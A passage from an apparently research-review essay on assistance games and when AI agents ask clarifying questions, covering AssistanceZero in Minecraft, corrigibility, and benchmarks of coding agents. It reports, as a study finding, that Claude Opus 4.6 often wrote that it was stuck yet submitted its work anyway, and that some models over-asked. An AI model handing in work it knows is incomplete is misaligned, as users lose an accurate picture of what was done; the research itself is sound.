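Here the sum runs over the possible houses θ, *s* is the current state of the grid, *a*_H and *a*_R are the person's and the assistant's actions, and *h*′ is the history after both. Since *h*′ includes the person's simulated reply, the belief changes during the search. A second formula, for games like this one, scores the assistant's action using the belief held just before that action. This gives the same average with less noise, and the next simulated action still uses the updated belief.

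Suppose the person has built a wall three blocks high, and the assistant estimates a 40 percent chance that the house needs a fourth row of eight blocks. If a correct block earns 1 and a wrong block loses 1, placing one block there earns −0.2 on average. A planner with a fixed belief calculates the same loss for each of the eight blocks, so it places none of them. But if the person promptly breaks any wrong block, the first one will reveal whether the other seven belong. Placing those seven only when they are right adds 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 on average. A planner that updates its belief can include this gain in its calculation and may place the first block as a probe. Javdani and colleagues' robot arm would have no reason to probe, because its planner assumes that the goal will be revealed at the next step whatever the arm does.

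In practice, a probe in Minecraft is usually worth less than this. The assistant can often learn the same thing by waiting for the person to start the next row, so a probe only saves time. Games can last 1,500 steps, but the algorithm discounts rewards by 5 percent per step, so a reward 90 steps away counts for less than 1 percent of its value. The assistant therefore has little reason to accept a loss now for information it will use much later.

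So AssistanceZero can plan actions in order to learn, but the experiments don't show that it does. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with a version whose belief stays fixed during the search, or test whether it ever accepts a loss to gain information. The behavior they describe could come from reacting to evidence alone. In one game, after the person outlined a foundation, the assistant dug it out. In another, the assistant worked out the shape of a roof from the first few blocks and continued it while the person built elsewhere.

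The assistant is also not cautious in the control engineers' sense, because its reward estimate is a plain average with no penalty for uncertainty. It has a reason to place a block it is only 60 percent sure of, so it will make some mistakes that the person has to correct.

### Playing with people

An assistant that learns from a person's actions needs a good model of how people act. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models. The two that chose moves purely to earn reward predicted real players' actions poorly and built much too fast. One finished 99 percent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for real players. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of real players with some planning. One of these models finished 75 percent of a house in ten minutes.

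Laidlaw and colleagues used that model to compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained more like today's language models, first to predict people's moves and then to imitate an expert human assistant. Building alone, the simulated person completed 90.0 percent of the house in 245 actions. The imitating assistant built 2.9 percent of the house and reduced the person's actions to 241, while AssistanceZero built 26.0 percent and reduced them to 179. They did not test full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to the game, partly because people would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

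Sixteen people then each built one house five times in a study. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an experienced human player who could not see the plan, in varying order. Participants did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (*p* < 0.05).

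### Corrections in place of questions

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In an example on the *AssistanceZero* project page, the assistant built stone walls one block too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped her break the rest.

The game gives the assistant no way to ask how tall the walls should be, and the assistant doesn't wait for approval before it places a block. It defers mainly by treating a correction as an order about similar blocks. If she had left the extra block, the assistant would have had no reason to remove the others. Deferring this way works well in Minecraft because a player can remove a wrong block with a single action, but it would not protect her from a mistake she couldn't undo. The assistance game that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed for language models does allow questions.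 It also rewards the assistant for meeting the user's goal only when the task ends, instead of after each correct move.

A correction also works only if the assistant interprets it correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person cannot correct a robot because of how the robot infers her goal. The person and the robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the person going first. One possible goal needs both new blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. She wants the first, but the robot gives it a probability of only 25 percent.

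She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she is working towards her goal and not thinking about what it will infer from her move. Someone who wanted the second shape could start with either block, so that person would begin at the side half the time. The robot's probability for the first shape rises only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40 percent, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and completed the same wrong shape. The robot makes this mistake whenever its initial probability for her goal is below one third.

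Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects her to choose moves it will understand. Someone who wanted the second shape would then start on top, which suits that shape equally well and avoids confusion. A block at the side therefore identifies the first shape, whatever the robot believed before. They prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result when signaling a goal does not reduce performance on the task and the person is fully rational. The approach needs care because Milli and Dragan found that a robot can do worse by mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher. Misunderstandings are easier to correct in Minecraft than in the two-block game because the person can keep breaking blocks until the assistant understands.

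### What an efficient learner can guarantee

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to come close to the best possible assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first guarantees for efficient learning in assistance games that repeat over *T* rounds. In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the one in the previous round, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, then responds and observes the reward that both receive.

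Their benchmark is the total that the best fixed pair of policies, one for each player, would have earned over the same *T* rounds. Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63 percent) of that total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as *T*^(3/4). The average shortfall per round shrinks as *T*^(−1/4), so reducing it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The players can do better if they agree in advance on a code that lets the person announce a new policy through a string of actions. The total shortfall then grows roughly as √*T*, and reducing the average to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds.

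No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 percent of the best possible result, unless two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe are different (RP and NP) are the same. The proof uses games in which the person's action is only a signal. Suppose she has one of six equally likely preferences and can send one of two signals. The assistant has three possible responses, which satisfy preferences {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}, and must assign one to each signal. The first response satisfies the most preferences, but any pair that includes it satisfies only five, while the other two together satisfy all six. With many signals and responses, finding the best combination is a well-known hard problem, and so is finding one guaranteed to achieve more than 63 percent of the best. This limit applies to the hardest games, so an assistant could still do much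 better in a game with as much regularity as Minecraft houses have.

The guarantees also require that the person's preferences do not depend on how the players have acted. With three preferences and two signals, an adversary who chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds can limit the players to an average of 1/2 per round, when the best fixed pair would have earned at least 2/3. Playing more rounds does not close this gap. Real people's preferences are unlikely to change in such a hostile way, but these results give no guarantee for an assistant that influences what a person wants.

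In these repeated games, the preference can change after every move, so learning what the person wants now may not help in the next round. The players mainly learn which action should stand for which preference. In Minecraft, a single goal lasts for hundreds of moves, so information about it stays useful throughout the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under one fixed preference to future work.

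## Coding and chat agents that stop to ask

Unlike the Minecraft assistant, which had no way to ask how tall a wall should be, coding and chat agents built on language models can stop at any point to ask the user a question. Each question delays the job and takes up the user's time, so an agent's choices about when to ask and when to guess are evidence of how it treats uncertainty.

### What Claude Code does in real use

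Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this choice in Claude Code, its coding agent, using 500,000 interactive sessions. It divides sessions into turns, which start when the agent begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Claude models did the classifying because privacy rules barred the researchers from reading the sessions.

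Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as goals became more complex, but the agent's questions increased faster. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software company Cosmic, reports that on the most complex goals Claude Code asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns and users interrupted in 7.1 percent. These figures do not appear in Anthropic's text and presumably come from its chart.

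Another sample, of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions, gave the most common reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
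| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent that offers a choice or asks for approval is deferring, but agents also stop for other reasons. An agent may be unable to continue without a password, and one that asks for a test result usually needs information about how the software behaves rather than what the user wants.

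Claude Code's default settings also make it wait for approval before each action, regardless of what the model would have done. New users turned this off in about 20 percent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. An agent has less reason to ask when people correct it without being asked, as with Milli and colleagues' robot.

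The study can't show whether the questions were needed, or how often the agent guessed when it should have asked. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex goals also differ from simple ones in several ways at once, since they involve more steps, leave more points open and may come from more experienced users. To check whether an agent asks at the right times, experimenters need tasks where they know what information is missing.

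### Tests with something missing

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made underspecified tasks by deleting information from well-specified ones. They ran agents on these tasks to see which deletions mattered, and kept 285 tasks. A simulated user could supply the deleted information if the agent asked for it.

Some models asked far more often on one kind of task than on another. On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that involve using software tools, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 percent of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in 50 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code repairs, the figures were 81, 11 and 0 percent. GPT-5.2 gained most from asking on the code repairs, solving 91 percent of them in at least one of three attempts, up from 69 percent without a user. But a language model used as a judge found too much clarification in 38 percent of the GPT-5.2 trials that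 included questions, compared with 8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks, half database queries and half code changes. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two conflicting instructions. An agent could not realistically pass without resolving every gap. A simulated person answered questions that targeted a gap and called all other questions irrelevant. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for database queries and the second is for code.

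| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |

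All four models missed many gaps, and in most cases about half or more of their questions were off target, though some of those may have been sensible questions that the test's designers had not anticipated. The two GPT models mostly failed to notice that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed but did not always act on its uncertainty. In 45 percent of the failures that a judge model classed as alignment failures, Claude had written that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

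Many gaps became visible only after some exploration. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions but not inspect the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 percent. An agent that asks late may have had no earlier sign of a problem.

Newer models do better, at least when they are told to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 software projects based on paid freelance jobs. The agents were told to question a simulated client before writing any code, so the test measures skill at asking more than the decision to ask. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67 percent of the projects. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, completed 6 percent without talking to the client, 49 percent after asking its own questions, and 75 percent when given the full requirements at the start. Its questions therefore closed about 62 percent of the gap between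 working without the client and having the full requirements.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models serving simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. The study counted each question as using 1 to 3 units of the customer's attention, with more units for questions that were hard to read or whose answers the agent could have found itself. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of attention as any other model. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking.

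### The probability at which asking pays

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to sort her customers by name. She might mean surname or first name, and the agent assigns surname the higher probability, *p*. Ten later steps will use the sorted list. If the agent guesses wrong, she finds out at the end and each step takes 2 minutes to redo, so a wrong guess adds *R* = 20 minutes. Asking her takes *c* = 3 minutes.

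Guessing loses (1 − *p*)*R* minutes on average, and asking loses *c*. Asking is better when

1 − *p* > *c*/*R*

which here means when the chance of error is above 15 percent. At 10 percent, guessing loses 2 minutes on average and asking loses 3, so the agent should guess.

The agent might also misunderstand the reply, with probability ε. The expected loss from asking is then *c* + ε*R*, so asking is worthwhile only when the chance of error without asking exceeds *c*/*R* + ε. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a rule of this form for agents that learn a user's preferences. In Li and colleagues' test, models gave wrong answers for 2.8 to 6.4 percent of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. With ε at 5 percent, the threshold in the example rises from 15 to 20 percent.

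The threshold also depends on how much later work uses the answer. If the agent never misunderstands, the figures are:

| Later steps that depend on the answer | Cost of a wrong guess | Asking pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 minutes | Never |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 30% |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 15% |
| 30 | 60 minutes | 5% |

If only two steps depend on the answer, asking is worthwhile only when the agent's guess has more than a 75 percent chance of being wrong. That can't happen when the agent chooses the likelier of two readings, because that choice is wrong at most half the time. If the chance of error is 10 percent, asking is worthwhile when more than 15 steps depend on the answer.

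A certainty-equivalent agent would never ask, however many steps depended on the answer. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 85 percent responds to uncertainty, and its threshold is right when ten steps depend on the answer. But it asks too readily when there are five such steps and not readily enough when there are thirty.

The user's habits affect *R*. If she is watching, spots the wrong order after three steps and takes 3 minutes to correct it, a wrong guess wastes only 9 minutes. The threshold is then 33 percent, even if thirty steps remain. If nobody would notice the mistake, or the agent can't undo it, *R* could be far larger than the time needed to redo the work.

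A question also loses value as the agent works. If the agent has already done five of the ten steps, an answer can save only the other five, and the threshold doubles to 30 percent. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this decline by withholding information from agents and supplying it at fixed points in the task. On MCP-Atlas, when agents received missing information about the goal after a tenth of the usual number of actions, their success rate over three attempts was 78 percent. The rate fell to 50 percent at three tenths and 39 percent at seven tenths, about the same as when they never received the information. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly.

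They conclude in their abstract that clarification after the midpoint of a task is worse than none, but their results on code repairs contradict this. Agents that learned the goal after nine tenths of the usual number of actions succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for agents that never learned it. Late clarification may have helped here because code is often easy to revise.

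In a companion test, three models ran 100 sessions each and could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions with questions, the first came on average 43 percent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is late for a question about the goal.

### Making questions depend on their value

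Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model do a calculation like the one above before each question. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then proposes some questions, imagines the possible replies to each and re-estimates the probabilities after every reply. The value of a question *q* is

VoI(*q*) = E[value of the best action after the reply] − value of the best action now

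The agent asks the question with the highest value minus cost, and acts when no question is worth its cost.

Unlike a confidence threshold, this rule accounts for the stakes. A correct guess was worth 1 point in an animal-guessing game and 10 in a medical version, so the same doubt justified more questions in the medical version. Across four kinds of task and several different penalties for asking a question, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it looks only one question ahead, so, like the hotel robot, it can miss two questions that are valuable only together.

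A coding agent can check directly whether the answer to a question matters. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that generates a program for each possible answer, runs the programs, and keeps the question only if they behave differently. For example, the agent would not ask whether to sort by surname or first name if both gave the same list. With all four coding agents, the method chose questions better than the other methods tested. However, it doesn't measure how much a difference matters, so a trivial change can pass the same check as a disastrous one.

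Even a sound rule can fail if its estimates are poor. Zhang and colleagues used their customer-service tasks to test a gate adapted from Dong and colleagues' method. It lowered the task score from 49.4 to 47.4 and did not reduce the burden on customers, which went from 29.5 to 30.7 on a 100-point scale. Their version weighed the burden of asking against how much the agent would learn about the customer's needs, but much of what an agent learns may make no difference to the task.

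A crude limit of one to three questions per task worked better, reducing the burden to 13.7 and the score to 44.7. Under a limit, asking a question now also leaves the agent with one fewer to ask later. Suppose an agent has one question left. It could ask something worth 4 now, but there is a 50 percent chance that something worth 10 will come up later. Saving the question is worth 5 on average, so the agent should guess for now.

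Zhang and colleagues' agent does not calculate this penalty. In their best version, the model checks each question it is about to ask against a record of what the user has said and what its tools have found. It then approves the question, replaces it with a better one or drops it. This reduced the burden further, to 12.0, with a score of 43.9.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search existing records for an answer, ask a person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 25 percent. Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there, so the second succeeds with probability 17 percent and the third with 10 percent. If a search costs 1 and a question costs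 8, the agent should search twice and then ask, because a third search would reduce the expected cost of asking by only 0.8.

One of their less intuitive results is that an agent with more work that doesn't depend on the answer can do better by asking earlier, since it can do that work while it waits for the reply.

Developers can also train a model to ask, without having it calculate anything when it does. Training on multi-turn outcomes scores a reply by how the whole conversation turns out, instead of by how people rate that reply alone. In the earlier example of the two March reports, people rated a clarifying question at 2 points. Under multi-turn scoring, the question would earn the 4 points for the right report it leads to, minus a penalty for the extra turn. If the penalty is 1, asking scores 3, and the best policy asks until one report is 87.5 percent likely instead of 75 percent.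 Gulati and colleagues list *CollabLLM* (2025) among methods that use simulated conversations to train the choice between asking and answering.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, by rewarding its questions directly. The model gained 0.3 points for a question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for any other. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had discovered. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about code.

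With four gaps in a task, a question that uncovers a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. The model should therefore ask whenever the chance of uncovering a new gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15 percent. This threshold doesn't depend on how many later steps rely on the answer. That is reasonable in these tasks, where missing any gap makes the task fail, but it would produce needless questions in jobs where some gaps hardly matter.

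### What the three tests find

The first test is whether agents respond to uncertainty, and the evidence that they do is suggestive but confounded. Pu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less when it could reliably infer the missing detail. But deleting a detail that the agent can't infer also changes its best guess, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, so recognizing its uncertainty did not lead it to ask.

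On the second test, a coding agent that could have continued but stops to ask gives up time for information. It is harder to tell whether it weighs that loss. Pu and colleagues varied how disruptive a question would seem by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user, with 300 trials for each description on MCP-Atlas. When the user was described as present and waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions, and the answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points. When the user was described as a busy executive, it asked 124, for a gain of 16.7 points. The 142 additional questions therefore added an average of 0.06 points each, compared with 0.13 for the first 124, so the agent seems to have dropped many of its less useful questions when the user was busy. But the first prompt also included an instruction not to guess, and the second included one to make reasonable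 assumptions about minor details. Following those instructions would produce the same pattern even if the agent did not weigh the loss.

Claude Code's higher rate of questions on complex goals is consistent with passing the third test, because an answer early in a long job usually affects more of the work, but other explanations fit equally well. If complex requests leave twice as many points open, an agent that asks about a fixed share of them will ask twice as often. The agent might also follow a rule such as "ask when the task looks hard". Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and such training can teach either a habit of asking or a calculation of whether asking is worthwhile.

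An experiment could separate these explanations by changing how many later steps depend on an answer while holding the ambiguity fixed. Suppose an agent has to add 20 date-handling functions to a program, and the request does not say whether the day or the month comes first. Nine out of ten existing files put the day first. In one version, the order affects only 2 functions, because the other 18 print just the year. In another version, it affects 18. The wording and the total amount of work are otherwise as similar as possible, so the agent is equally likely to notice the ambiguity. The user reviews the work only at the end, and the agent has to pause while it waits for a reply. If it could keep working, having more unrelated work would give it a separate reason to ask early, which Wang, Liu and Wang identified.

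If redoing a function takes 2 minutes and asking a question takes 3, as before, an answer is worth 0.4 minutes in the first version and 3.6 in the second. An agent that plans ahead should therefore ask only in the second. Two more comparisons would help identify the other agents.

| Change to the task | Certainty-equivalent | Asks below a fixed confidence | Asks when work looks hard | Plans ahead |
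|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions affected rise from 2 to 18 | No change | No change | No change | Asks more |
| With 10 functions affected, agreement among files falls from 9 in 10 to 6 in 10 | No change | Asks more | No change | Asks more |
| Functions that don't depend on the order become harder | No change | No change | Asks more | No change |

Gulati and colleagues came closest to this design, because information supplied later can affect less of the work. But they measured how much the information helped when agents received it, and did not test whether agents ask more often when it would help more.

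A model trained to ask whenever a detail comes up in many places could still pass the first comparison. Another version of the task could expose this habit by having all 18 functions get their dates from a single shared function. The detail would matter in just as many places, but a wrong guess would now take one 2-minute edit to fix instead of 36 minutes of edits, so an agent that weighed the value of the answer would stop asking.
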